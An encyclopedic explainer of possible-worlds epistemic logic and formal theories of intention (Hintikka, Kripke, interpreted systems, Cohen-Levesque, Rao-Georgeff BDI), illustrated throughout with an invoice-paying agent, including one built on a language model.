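# Formal representation of what an AI agent believes or intends across possible situations

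## What does it mean to describe a belief by a set of possible situations?

Epistemic logic describes mathematically what an agent knows or believes, and related logics describe what it intends. An agent can be a person, a robot or a program that pays invoices, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) extends the term to the wires and message buffers of a computer system. Philosophers did most of the early work. Computer scientists and economists took it up when they wanted to know what one component of a network, or one party to a bargain, could conclude from the information it had. People need similar descriptions of AI systems, because they can't judge whether a system acted properly unless they can state what it believed at the time.

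A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every proposition under discussion is true or false. An agent with limited information cannot tell which world is actual, but it can rule some out. The set of worlds that remain describes the agent's beliefs, since it believes whatever is true in all of them. Ruling out more worlds therefore adds to its beliefs.

### Hintikka's idea

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this approach in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first book-length treatment of the logic of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, "agent c knows A" means that A is the case in all possible worlds compatible with what c knows. The 1962 book used consistent sets of sentences in place of worlds, but by 1969 Hintikka was writing about worlds directly. *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang,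 2023) quotes a passage in which he held that ascribing an attitude such as belief to someone involves "a division of all possible worlds" into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. He added that these are only the worlds we can tell apart in the language we use for the ascription. So a description with two propositions has at most four combinations of facts to consider, however complicated the real situation is.

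*Possible Worlds Semantics* (1994), a web page on theories of agents, illustrates the procedure with a poker player who holds the ace of spades and wants to work out her opponents' hands. She could write every possible deal of the pack on its own sheet of paper, then throw away each sheet that conflicts with what she knows, starting with those on which somebody else has the ace of spades. The deals on the remaining sheets are what Hintikka called her epistemic alternatives. She believes whatever is true in all of them and has no belief either way about anything that is true in only some.

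The possible worlds are part of how we describe a belief, and the description doesn't assume that poker players keep a list of these worlds in their heads. The same definition therefore applies to a person, a database and a neural network, however each works inside. But it doesn't provide a way to find out which worlds a particular agent has ruled out.

### Kripke's truth conditions

Hintikka's definition, as the encyclopedia words it, is circular because it uses "knows" to define "knows". The semantics that the American logician Saul Kripke published in 1963 avoids this by starting with the worlds and a relation between them and defining the rest in terms of these. Fagin and colleagues credit Rudolf Carnap with suggesting the possible-worlds approach in the 1940s and list seven logicians, including Hintikka and Kripke, who developed it independently over the following two decades.

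These logicians had to explain what "necessarily" and "possibly" mean. The truth of a sentence formed with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts. If A is false, for example, "not A" is true, whatever A is about. "Necessarily" is different, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* shows with "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets". Both are true, but only the first is necessarily true. The truth of "necessarily A" must therefore depend on more than whether A is true in the actual world. In Kripke's semantics, it also depends on whether A is true in other worlds.

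A possible-worlds model (also called a Kripke model or Kripke structure) has three parts:

- a set of worlds;
- an accessibility relation, which fixes for each world the worlds that are accessible from it;
- a record of which basic propositions are true in which world.

Truth is always truth at a world. A basic proposition is true at a world w if the record lists it as true there, and "not" and "and" behave as usual. The two new operators, written □ and ◇, have these conditions:

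- □φ ("necessarily φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇φ ("possibly φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at one or more of the worlds accessible from w.

We can define either operator using the other, since ◇φ is equivalent to ¬□¬φ. That is, φ is possible when its negation is not necessary.

What □ means depends on the accessibility relation. If the accessible worlds are later moments of time, □φ means φ will always be the case. If they are the morally acceptable variants of w, it means φ ought to be the case. If they are the worlds an agent has not ruled out when it is in w, it means the agent knows or believes φ. Logicians write Kφ for knowledge and Bφ for belief. The dual ¬K¬φ means that φ is possible for all the agent knows.

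### An invoice and four worlds

Suppose a payment agent is handling an invoice, where a stands for "the manager approved it" and g for "the goods arrived". Each proposition can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. The agent can read the approval register but can't see the warehouse, so it can tell two worlds apart only if a is true in one and false in the other.

| World | a: approved | g: goods arrived | Worlds the agent does not rule out there |
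|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | w1, w2 |
| w2 (actual) | true | false | w1, w2 |
| w3 | false | true | w3, w4 |
| w4 | false | false | w3, w4 |

In the actual world, w2, the manager has approved the invoice and the goods have not arrived. At w2, the agent considers only w1 and w2 possible. Proposition a is true in both, so Ka is true at w2, meaning the agent knows that the manager approved the invoice. Proposition g is true in w1 and false in w2, so Kg and K¬g are both false at w2, meaning the agent does not know whether the goods arrived.

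The same table can be used to check whether the agent knows that it does not know g. For K¬Kg to be true at w2, ¬Kg must be true at both w1 and w2. It is, because in either world the agent considers both w1 and w2 possible, and g is true in only one of them. So the agent knows that it does not know g. Suppose a programmer gives the agent the rule "pay only if you know both a and g". The agent correctly holds the invoice in w2, but because it does not know g, it also holds the invoice in w1, where the supplier has delivered and should be paid. A telephone call to the warehouse would fix this by ruling out one of the two worlds.

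The agent has ruled out the worlds w3 and w4, but without them the possible-worlds model could not show that the agent's knowledge of a depends on the register. Ka ∨ K¬a is true at all four worlds, which means that the agent would have known about a refusal just as it knows about the approval.

### Four conditions on the relation

So far the relation could be anything. Logicians get different notions of knowledge and belief by requiring it to have certain properties, and each property makes a particular formula valid, that is, true at every world whatever the facts recorded there. Four of these pairs matter most. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the letter M for the formula that most authors call T.)

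| Name | Formula | Condition on the relation | Reading for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | □φ → ◇φ | serial: from every world at least one world is accessible | its beliefs do not contradict one another |
| T | □φ → φ | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | what it knows is true |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | transitive: if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w | if it knows something, it knows that it does |
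| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v | if it does not know something, it knows that it does not |

For D, if no world is accessible from a given world, every formula is trivially true in all the accessible worlds, so the agent believes both g and ¬g. Seriality excludes such worlds. For T, if φ is true in every accessible world and the actual world is one of them, φ is actually true. For 4, suppose φ is true at every world one step from w. Transitivity means that any world two steps away is also one step away, so φ is true there too, as □□φ requires. For 5, suppose the agent does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, u is also accessible from every world v accessible from w, so the agent does not know φ at any such v. The agent therefore knows at w that it does not know φ.

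Under any accessibility relation, an agent knows every formula that is true at all worlds in the model, and if it knows both φ and that φ implies ψ, it also knows ψ. It therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which is an idealisation because no real reasoner does this.

Adding T, 4 and 5 to these two principles gives the system S5. A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive, so it divides the worlds into separate groups within which the agent cannot tell one world from another. The invoice table has two such groups. Replacing T with the weaker D gives KD45, in which the agent has consistent beliefs and full insight into them, but the beliefs need not be true. According to *Logical Foundations*, Michael Wooldridge's lecture slides on multi-agent systems, S5 is a common choice for idealised knowledge and KD45 for idealised belief.

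For a single agent the two systems differ in a way one can picture. Fagin and colleagues prove that an S5 agent can always be described by one set of worlds, with the actual world somewhere inside it. A KD45 agent needs a set of worlds plus a separate "real" world, which may lie outside the set. Everything that separates knowledge from belief in these logics comes down to whether the actual world must be among those the agent has left. (With two or more agents the pictures are no longer this simple.)

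Not everyone accepts S5 as the logic of knowledge. Hintikka's own system was S4, which has T and 4 but lacks 5, according to *Epistemic logic* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Modal Logics and Philosophy*. Philosophers have criticized formula 5 most strongly, and Fagin and colleagues use a story to show why. Fred's wife tells him that she is going to visit her friend Alice, and he forgets. For all he can remember, she may have said that she was visiting her brother Bob. But she had quarrelled with Bob the week before, and Fred would have remembered if she had mentioned him. A moment's reflection would therefore rule Bob out, but Fred does not reflect, as people often don't.

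The payment agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the warehouse sends it a receipt whenever goods arrive. In w1 it has a receipt, so it considers only w1 possible. In w2 it has no receipt, but it still considers both w1 and w2 possible because it never draws a conclusion from a missing receipt. This relation is reflexive and transitive, so T and 4 hold. It is not Euclidean, because w1 and w2 are both accessible from w2 while w2 is not accessible from w1. At w2 the agent does not know g, but it considers w1 possible, and in w1 it does know g. So at w2 it does not know that it does not know g. In a case like this, formula 5 requires the agent to use the absence of a message as information. Whether that is reasonable depends on the agent. Fagin and colleagues likewise doubt that there is one true notion of knowledge, and they choose the formulas to suit the application.

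### A stale record

The payment agent now gets a copy of the warehouse log that lists the goods as received. The warehouse has since found that the entry belonged to another order and corrected the log, but the copy is unchanged and the agent believes it. The agent also still reads the register correctly, so at w2 it has ruled out every world except w1, in which the manager approved the invoice and the goods arrived. Only w1 is accessible from w1 as well. The register shows no approval in w3 and w4, so only w3 is accessible from those two worlds.

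At w2 the agent believes both a and g because both are true at w1. It is right about a, but g is false at w2. Condition T fails because w2 is not accessible from itself, and the formula Bg → g is false there. Under the rule "pay if you believe both a and g", the agent pays for goods that never arrived.

The other three conditions still hold. Every world has an accessible world, so the agent's beliefs are consistent, and the relation is transitive and Euclidean, so the agent has complete insight into what it believes. An agent that meets these conditions is called a KD45 agent. The goods did arrive in the only world this agent considers possible, so its belief in g is correct there. Hence B(Bg → g) is true at w2, which means the agent believes that if it believes g, then g is true. The Euclidean condition makes every accessible world accessible from itself, so any KD45 agent takes its own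 beliefs to be correct. The payment agent therefore cannot find its mistake by examining its beliefs, however carefully, and somebody has to compare them with the warehouse.

In a second story about Fred, again from Fagin and colleagues, he refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs, although nothing he has seen rules it out. Harry is drug-free in every world Fred is willing to consider, and Fred says that he "knows" it. If Harry does take drugs, Fred has excluded the actual world, just as the payment agent has. The relation does not show that Fred excluded it out of stubbornness and the agent because of bad data.

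An agent's beliefs can all be true even if the accessibility relation is not reflexive. Fagin and colleagues construct a possible-worlds model with two worlds, s and t, and a single proposition that is true in both. Only t is accessible from either world. An agent in s has therefore excluded the actual world, but t matches s in every respect that the language can express, so all the agent's beliefs are true and every formula of S5 holds. T corresponds exactly to reflexivity only when we vary the facts. It is true under every possible record of what holds at s and t if and only if each world is accessible from itself. In practice, an agent can be right in every case at hand and still rule out worlds that it has no grounds to rule out. Detecting this requires changing the facts and checking whether the agent's beliefs change with them.

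### Where the relation comes from

In the invoice example, the relation came from a remark about what the agent could see. A real computer system needs a firmer basis for the relation. Marek Sergot reports in his course notes, *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (2008), a common criticism that possible-worlds models don't clearly correspond to the states of a running system, and that it is unclear what the relation stands for. Interpreted systems, which Fagin and colleagues set out at length, meet this criticism by starting from the system's states.

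Each agent in the system has a local state, which holds all the information it has at a given moment, such as the values of its variables or the contents of its database. The environment also has a state, which covers whatever belongs to no agent, such as messages in transit. A global state lists the local state of every agent together with the state of the environment. The designer specifies which global states can occur, and these are the worlds. Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if and only if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows φ at a global state if φ is true at every global state it cannot distinguish from that one.

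The relation "having the same local state" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so every interpreted system obeys S5. Much of the philosophical dispute over formula 5 therefore does not apply here. Kφ means that the information in the agent's local state is enough to guarantee that φ is true. Sergot calls this a bird's-eye notion of knowledge, one that outside observers attribute to the agent. It does not imply that the agent has done the reasoning or could answer a question about φ.

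Applying the construction to the invoice reproduces the earlier table. The environment's state records whether the manager approved and whether the goods arrived, so there are four combinations. The agent's local state is the register entry it has read, "approved" or "not approved". Two global states share a local state exactly when they have the same value of a.

In Sergot's main example, a sender must send one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver waits for the bit and then acknowledges it forever. The sender has four local states (the bit is 0 or 1, with or without an acknowledgement) and the receiver has three (0, 1 or nothing yet). Only six of the twelve combinations, or global states, can occur. While the receiver has nothing, its local state is compatible with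 both values of the bit, so it does not know which is correct. Once it has received a 0, the sender's bit is 0 in every global state compatible with its local state, so it knows the bit. It does not know whether the sender has received an acknowledgement, because its own local state is the same either way.

The receiver's knowledge depends on the list of six global states. If the line could turn a 1 into a 0, the list would also include a global state in which the sender has 1 and the receiver holds 0. The receiver would then no longer know the bit, even though its own state and program would be unchanged. Knowledge in an interpreted system is relative to a specification of what can happen. If the specification omits a real possibility, the agent will count as knowing something it does not know.

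In the example of the stale record, suppose the agent's local state contains the register entry and the copy of the log. If the specification includes a global state in which the copy lists the goods as received but the goods are missing, the agent can never know g from the copy, because it cannot distinguish that state from one in which the copy is accurate. On this account the agent lacks knowledge but has made no mistake. Representing its false belief requires a second, narrower relation, which leads from each global state to those that share the agent's local state and in which the copy is up to date. Provided that every local state has at least one such global state, this relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, and the logic is KD45. The agent's error is then its assumption that the copy is current. Whether the agent makes that assumption is a factual question, which an engineer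 can answer for a conventional payment program by checking whether the code tests the date of the copy.

Interpreted systems can also include time. A run is a sequence of global states, one for each moment, and a system is a set of runs. A set of runs can represent how knowledge grows or disappears as messages arrive, and what an agent is trying to bring about.

### A language model as the agent

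Many payment agents could now be built on a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. Training sets the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it continues a given text, and these normally stay the same from one answer to the next. The context is the text the model has available when it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any searches or queries. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. Many instances can share the same weights but have entirely different contexts.

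Adding tools and stored memory turns a language model into an agent that can pay an invoice. Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed form, for instance to look up the approval register or issue a payment. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Stored memory is text that the software keeps outside the context and can insert into a later one. The agent may well receive a copy of the warehouse log this way, days after somebody corrected the original. Two instances with identical weights may then differ about the same invoice because only one has the copy in its context.

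The natural choice for an instance's local state is its context together with the weights. A note in stored memory becomes part of that state only when the software loads it. The strict relation of an interpreted system then applies as before, and one can work out what the instance has the information to know. The narrower relation, which represents what the instance believes, is much harder to obtain. For example, a context may contain both the copy of the log and a warning that the copy is out of date, and no passage of code determines which one the language model will rely on.

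## How are goals, plans and intentions represented?

The worlds an agent has not ruled out represent its beliefs, and the worlds it is committed to bringing about represent its intentions. But a set of worlds alone doesn't show that the agent is committed to them. The set would be the same if the payment agent merely preferred to pay an invoice, or predicted that it would. Logicians who wanted to represent intentions therefore needed an account of what commitment adds, and most took theirs from the American philosopher Michael Bratman.

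### Plans as commitments

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman described intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out, rejecting the common view that they are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose the payment agent has heard from the warehouse that the goods arrived, and decides on Monday to pay the supplier on Friday. It must now work out how to make the payment, for example which account to use, and turn down other plans that would make the payment impossible. If the bank rejects the payment on Friday, the agent should notice and try again, provided it still thinks it can succeed. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) say that a logic of intention must capture these three behaviors, among other things.

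Bratman also described how intentions should relate to beliefs, and the computer scientist Munindar Singh reviews Bratman's requirements in the book chapter *Intentions*. An agent's intentions should be consistent with one another and with its beliefs, so it should not intend to pay if it believes that it will not pay. It may, however, intend to pay without believing that it will succeed. If it believes that it must log in to the bank to pay, it should intend to log in. But it does not have to intend every effect it foresees. Bratman's example is a bomber who intends to bomb a munitions plant and believes that this will also blow up the school next door, but does not intend to blow up the school. It is hard to design a logic that requires an agent to intend the necessary means but not the foreseen side effects, because the agent believes that both will accompany its success.

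An agent can believe that it will do something without intending to do it. For example, an agent that knows about a fault in its own software may believe that it will pay an invoice twice, and may be doing all it can to prevent this. Treating intention as a kind of belief might seem simpler, but it misses this difference. Singh discusses a definition of this sort by James Allen (1984), in which an agent intends a future action if it believes that it will carry out a plan containing that action. Such a belief also gives the agent no reason to try again after a failure, whereas a commitment would.

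### Choice plus persistence

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents one of the first logics of intention to follow Bratman. It takes belief and choice as basic and defines intention from them in stages. Creel and colleagues restate these definitions but write "choose" for the operator that Cohen and Levesque called "goal".

A possible world in this logic is a whole course of events, past and future. The agent's belief relation satisfies KD45. A second accessibility relation specifies the worlds the agent has chosen. It must be serial, so that the agent's choices are consistent, and it must be a subset of the belief relation. The subset condition is called "realism" because it stops an agent from choosing a world it believes impossible.

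Let p stand for "the agent has paid the invoice" and e for "the budget is empty". Neither is true yet. The agent believes paying will empty the budget, and it chooses to pay.

| Course of events | Does the agent believe it possible? | Does the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| h1: it pays, and the budget is then empty | yes | yes |
| h2: it does not pay, and money remains | yes | no |
| h3: it pays, and money remains | no | no |

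CHOOSE φ is true when φ is true in every world the agent has chosen. LATER φ means that φ is false now and will be true at some later time. The agent in the table chooses LATER p, because the only world it has chosen is h1, where it pays.

An agent has an achievement goal of φ if it chooses LATER φ and believes that φ is false now. A persistent goal adds a condition on giving up:

P-GOAL φ = CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ B¬φ ∧ BEFORE(Bφ ∨ B(never φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

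BEFORE(x, y) means that if y ever comes true, x comes true first. So the agent must keep choosing worlds in which it pays later until it believes that it has paid or that it never will. Then it has to stop, because realism limits its choice to worlds it believes possible, and it doesn't pay later in any of those.

An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a fault sends the payment while the agent believes it is saving a draft, the supplier gets the money but the agent has not done what it intended. An agent can also intend that φ be true without yet knowing which action will achieve this. Its persistent goal is then to have brought φ about by some action, having believed just beforehand that some action of its own would make φ true. The action it performed must also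 have made φ true in at least one of the worlds it had chosen.

These release conditions are strict. If the manager withdraws the approval on Wednesday, the agent remains committed to paying, because it does not believe that it has paid and has no reason to think that it never will. Cohen and Levesque call such a commitment fanatical. They also define a relativized kind, which the agent may give up when it believes that some other stated condition holds. Withdrawal of approval would be a sensible condition to include here.

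### A separate relation for intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention its own accessibility relation, with the same status as those for belief and goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and goals in this logic are desires that the agent has chosen and that are consistent with each other. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, point out that "BDI" can refer to Bratman's philosophy, Rao and Georgeff's logic, or programming frameworks that store beliefs, desires and intentions as data.

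Each possible world in this logic is a time tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches represent the agent's choices. For example, the payment agent pays on one path and holds the invoice on another. If the agent is also unsure about the facts, it considers several trees. A decision tree shows both choices and uncertainty in one diagram, whereas Rao and Georgeff turn each outcome of a chance node into a separate world and keep the decisions as branches inside it. They also mark whether an action succeeds or fails, because a payment that the bank rejects differs from both a successful payment and no attempt at all.

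Something is optional if it holds on at least one path from the present moment, and inevitable if it holds on all of them. Goals and intentions work the same way as beliefs, so the agent intends whatever is true in all its intention-accessible trees. Every belief-accessible tree must contain a goal-accessible sub-world, which is the same tree with some branches removed, and every goal-accessible tree must contain an intention-accessible sub-world. Rao and Georgeff call the condition on beliefs and goals strong realism. An agent that satisfies both conditions narrows the futures it believes possible to those it wants, and then to those it will pursue.

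Belief again follows KD45, while goals and intentions only have to be consistent and closed under implication. The other main axioms are these:

- If the agent intends that payment be an option, it also has this as a goal, and if it has this as a goal, it believes that payment is an option. It need not believe that it will pay.
- If the agent intends to perform a single basic action next, it performs it, successfully or not.
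- The agent believes that it has the goals and intentions that it has, and it notices every basic action that occurs, though perhaps not whether the action succeeded.
- The agent gives up every intention sooner or later. This axiom has the name "no infinite deferral".

None of these axioms specifies how long the agent should keep an intention. Rao and Georgeff treat that as a separate choice of commitment strategy and define three such strategies.

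| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention to pay until | If the manager withdraws the approval | If the bank closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has paid | keeps it | cannot recognise that payment is impossible |
| Single-minded | it believes it has paid, or no longer believes that payment is an option | keeps it | drops it on finding out |
| Open-minded | it believes it has paid, or no longer has payment as a goal | drops it once payment is no longer a goal | drops it on finding out |

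The last entry for the blindly committed agent follows from the axioms. An intention requires a matching goal, and a goal requires a matching belief, so an agent that intends to pay must believe that payment is an option. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has paid, so until then it can't come to believe that payment is impossible, whatever the bank tells it. The axiom of no infinite deferral also requires it to give up the intention eventually, so it must eventually come to believe that it has paid, even if the account is closed.

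Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are all true, and an agent with their relativized commitment corresponds to an open-minded one. An agent can also mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. It can then stop wanting to pay a supplier, but it does not keep switching between bank accounts once it has picked one. Singh doubts that such rules can determine how long an agent should persist, because this also depends on the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives and on the effort of reconsidering them.

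### Does the agent intend to empty the budget?

The payment agent intends to pay and believes that paying will empty the budget. Most people would say that it does not intend to empty the budget, any more than someone who goes to the dentist intends to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff call this the side-effect problem.

Realism produces the unwanted answer in Cohen and Levesque's logic. It requires every world the agent chooses to be one the agent believes possible. The agent pays in all its chosen worlds and believes that paying empties the budget, so the budget ends up empty in all of them, as it does in h1. The agent has therefore chosen an empty budget. Realism also makes the agent choose anything it considers inevitable. An agent that believes before dawn that the sun will rise has chosen the sunrise, and because it will keep choosing it until the sun is up, it even has a persistent goal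 of sunrise.

Cohen and Levesque block the inference about the budget at the next stage, which requires the agent to keep its goal over time. Suppose the agent learns on Tuesday that the finance department has added money to the budget. It now believes h3 is possible and can choose to pay with money left over. If it does, it no longer chooses an empty budget, although it believes neither that the budget is empty nor that it will never be empty. The release condition lets an agent drop a persistent goal only if it holds one of those two beliefs, so e was not a persistent goal on Monday and the agent did not intend it.

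This defence only works if the agent's belief changes. Suppose the agent always sees the balance, never changes its mind about what the payment will do, and eventually pays. It then chooses an empty budget from the first day until it believes the budget is empty. That is all a persistent goal requires, so the agent counts as committed to emptying the budget. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains, both in the original theory and in their revised version. The theory also has the odd result that the agent's commitments on Monday depend on what the finance department does on Tuesday.

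Rao and Georgeff require a solution that works however firmly the agent holds its beliefs. Strong realism meets this requirement because it requires every belief-accessible tree to have a goal-accessible sub-world, but doesn't require every goal-accessible tree to be part of a belief-accessible one. Three trees are enough for the invoice example.

| Time tree | Paths from the present | Accessible for |
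|---|---|---|
| t1 | pay, and the budget is empty; or hold the invoice, and money remains | belief |
| t2 | pay, and the budget is empty | goals and intentions |
| t3 | pay, and money remains | goals and intentions |

The tree t2 is t1 with one branch removed, so strong realism holds. The agent pays in both t2 and t3, so it intends to pay. Money remains in t3, so it does not intend to empty the budget. It still believes that payment will empty the budget, because that is true in t1, the only tree it believes possible. These results hold even if the agent keeps this belief forever.

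The solution depends on t3, a future that the agent believes impossible. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent can have such a tree among its goals, but their logic doesn't require one. Without t3, the same agent would intend to empty the budget, so whoever builds the possible-worlds model decides whether the agent intends this side effect by including t3 or leaving it out. Adding such a tree can also remove an intention that the agent should have. Bratman held that an agent should intend the necessary means to its ends, and the payment agent believes that it can pay only after logging in. A tree in which it pays without logging in would let it intend the payment but not the login. Cohen and Levesque's realism has the opposite problem, because the agent chooses the side effect as well as the means.

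Bratman's account suggests how to decide whether t3 belongs in the model, because an intention to empty the budget would show in the agent's later reasoning. If the payment left some money over, an agent with this intention would look for something else to spend it on. It would also turn down an offer to top up the budget. A department that must spend its allocation by year end might well behave like this. An agent that only wants to pay its supplier would accept the extra money. An observer could test for these differences, even though both agents make the same payment and foresee the same result.

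An agent that does not intend to empty the budget may still be responsible for doing so. Singh borrows Bratman's distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally. For example, someone who intends to load a photocopier picks up a particular ream of paper knowingly, without having planned to use that one. Singh would not use such unintended results to explain why an agent acted, but he thinks they may help estimate its priorities. He is also willing to let an artificial agent intend all the logical consequences of what it intends. A designer can require the agent to work out its priorities beforehand and then hold it responsible for whatever it does.

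### Does persistence lead to success?

Cohen and Levesque's theory yields the desirable result that a committed agent achieves what it intends under certain conditions. Singh objected in 1992 that this is too easy to prove, because the proof doesn't require the agent to do anything. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that is very unlikely to be fulfilled. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent eventually gives this one up. Before it does, it must believe either that the goal is fulfilled or that it never will be. If it never comes to believe that the goal will never be fulfilled, it must believe that the goal is fulfilled, and if its beliefs on the subject are always true, the goal is fulfilled.

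The proof is valid, but its assumptions can all be true only when the goal comes about anyway, so it doesn't explain why agents succeed. In *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, Singh complains that earlier theories obtained success "by fiat". A cash machine may intend to give a customer money but be unable to because its rollers have jammed. Singh therefore represents know-how separately from intention. An agent knows how to achieve something if it can force the result through its own actions and knows at each step which action to choose. Someone who can dial any combination on a safe is able to open it, but knows how to open it only if they know the right combination.

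Rao and Georgeff point out that their own logic has the same weakness. They prove that committed agents with true beliefs achieve their ends, but note that the result holds whether or not the agents act on their intentions. They then consider a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and, after each one, still believes what it had expected to believe. They prove that such an agent will come to believe it has reached its end, and that it will actually reach it if its beliefs are true. In a later chapter, *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff treat the claim that persistence is enough for success as a major weakness of Cohen and Levesque's theory. They also prefer to express commitment in rules for revising intentions rather than in the definition of intention, so that what an agent intends at one time does not depend on what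 happens later.

Singh's two other objections are that Cohen and Levesque's definitions rule out ordinary behaviour. Under these definitions, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent that intends to press "pay" has the goal of having just pressed it, and an agent can only have a goal that it believes is unfulfilled. Immediately after the first press, that goal is already fulfilled, so the agent can't intend to press "pay" again. An agent also can't pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance exactly how the steps will alternate, because it must believe beforehand that the whole sequence is about to happen. A payment agent that handles hundreds of invoices would run into both problems every day.

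Creel and colleagues answer all three objections by redefining intention so that an agent intends an action together with an expected outcome. Pressing "pay" for the second invoice has a different outcome from pressing it for the first, so the agent can intend both. They say the same of a lumberjack, who wants each stroke of the axe to cut deeper than the last. To allow for several intentions at once, they separate weak from strong intention. An agent with a weak intention is committed to bringing something about but may not yet have a complete plan. A strong intention adds a belief that a particular action, starting now, will achieve it. They also assume that an agent eventually forms a strong intention if it keeps its goal and does not come to believe it hopeless. The agent then succeeds if it is right about its plan.

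The first two changes remove the difficulties they address. The answer to the objection about success is weaker. It makes success depend on an action and on a correct belief about what that action will do, which is close to Singh's know-how. But the agent still has to find a plan that works, which is the hard part when the goal is unlikely, and the theory assumes that the agent will believe it has found one.

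### Plans as entries in a database

These theories also specify little about when the agent should act, so an agent that pays an invoice ten years late has still met the goal of eventually paying it. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate the problem with a household robot. The first version drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another. The second keeps its commitments but puts off the shopping until the last moment, when an open bridge delays it and it reaches the shop just after closing time. The third can schedule its tasks but can't reschedule them, so when it has to clean the house at noon, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip.

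Van Zee and colleagues develop a proposal that Yoav Shoham made in 2009, in which a planner decides what the agent should do and a database records what the agent believes and has decided. An intention is an action paired with a time, such as "pay invoice A, Monday". The database keeps all its entries consistent with one another as the planner adds new ones. A payment agent built on a language model might keep similar pairs in a to-do list in its stored memory, but nothing checks that list for consistency unless a programmer adds a check. According to Agiollo and Omicini, people who build agents from machine-learning systems increasingly ignore notions like belief and intention because they consider them unnecessary.

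The database holds two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs do not depend on the agent's plans, and they include beliefs about which actions are possible. Weak beliefs follow from the agent's strong beliefs and intentions together. If the agent intends to pay invoice A on Monday, it weakly believes that the supplier will have the money afterwards. An agent may intend an action without believing that its preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. For example, it may plan to pay on Friday without knowing whether the money will be there, and assume for the time being that it will. Bratman was stricter and wanted agents to intend the necessary means as well.

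The beliefs and intentions together are coherent if the agent weakly believes that it is possible to perform all its intended actions jointly. It isn't enough that each is possible separately. Van Zee and colleagues use the case of Bobby, who has enough money to buy groceries or cleaning equipment but not both. The payment agent is in the same position if it has a budget of 1,000 euros, an invoice A for 700 euros to pay on Monday (time 0) and an invoice B for 600 euros to pay on Tuesday (time 1). Write do(A)₀ for paying A at time 0, do(B)₁ for paying B at time 1, and ◇₀ for what is possible at time 0. The agent then believes:

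◇₀do(A)₀ ∧ ◇₀do(B)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(do(A)₀ ∧ do(B)₁)

The agent can keep either plan, but the two together are incoherent because they need 1,300 euros, which is more than it has. Listing the preconditions of single actions would not reveal this, because the agent has enough money for each invoice separately. The logic therefore gives every sequence of actions its own precondition.

The side-effect problem does not arise here in its earlier form, because the agent intends the actions listed in the database, and an empty budget is not an action. If paying an invoice empties the budget, the agent weakly believes that this will happen but does not intend it. Because the database lists only actions, it also can't record an intention to bring about an empty budget by whatever means, which the planner would have to handle.

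Coherence only requires that the intended actions be jointly possible, so it can also commit the agent to something nobody planned. Van Zee and colleagues note that Bobby's two purchases become coherent if the robot can rob a bank in between. If robbery is the only way to afford both, the database may entail that Bobby will rob a bank, even if Bobby would do anything to avoid it. The same problem would arise if the payment agent could transfer 300 euros from the payroll account on Monday night. Its plans to pay A and B would then be coherent, and the transfer would follow from them without being listed as an intention. To prevent this, a designer has to anticipate the transfer and explicitly exclude it.

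## Must the agent believe everything that follows from its beliefs?

The payroll transfer follows from the payment agent's plans even though nobody listed it as an intention. Beliefs have the same problem in a more general form. If q follows from p, then q is true in every world where p is true, so an agent that believes p also believes q. This holds under any accessibility relation, so dropping axioms D, T, 4 or 5 doesn't prevent it.

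Logicians call this logical omniscience. It is harmless in many applications, but Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe some where it isn't. For example, some encryption is secure only because attackers can't factor large numbers. The factors of a number follow from the number itself, so by the definition every attacker already knows them.

Defining belief as truth in every world the agent considers possible also misleads an auditor. Suppose the payment agent's invoice file contains r, "invoice 212 charges for delivery 17", and its ledger contains s, "we have already paid for delivery 17". Its instructions contain the rule (r ∧ s) → d, where d is "invoice 212 is a duplicate". The agent pays the invoice without comparing the file with the ledger. All three stored statements are true in every world it considers possible, so d is true there as well, and by the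 definition the agent believed that it was paying a duplicate. An auditor who relied on this would accuse it of knowingly paying twice, when it had only failed to compare two records. The auditor might then try to correct the agent's goals instead of adding a step to its program that checks for duplicates.

The auditor may still want to establish that the agent had enough information to find the duplicate, and the interpreted-systems definition of knowledge is suitable for that. But the auditor also needs a way to describe what the agent actually concluded.

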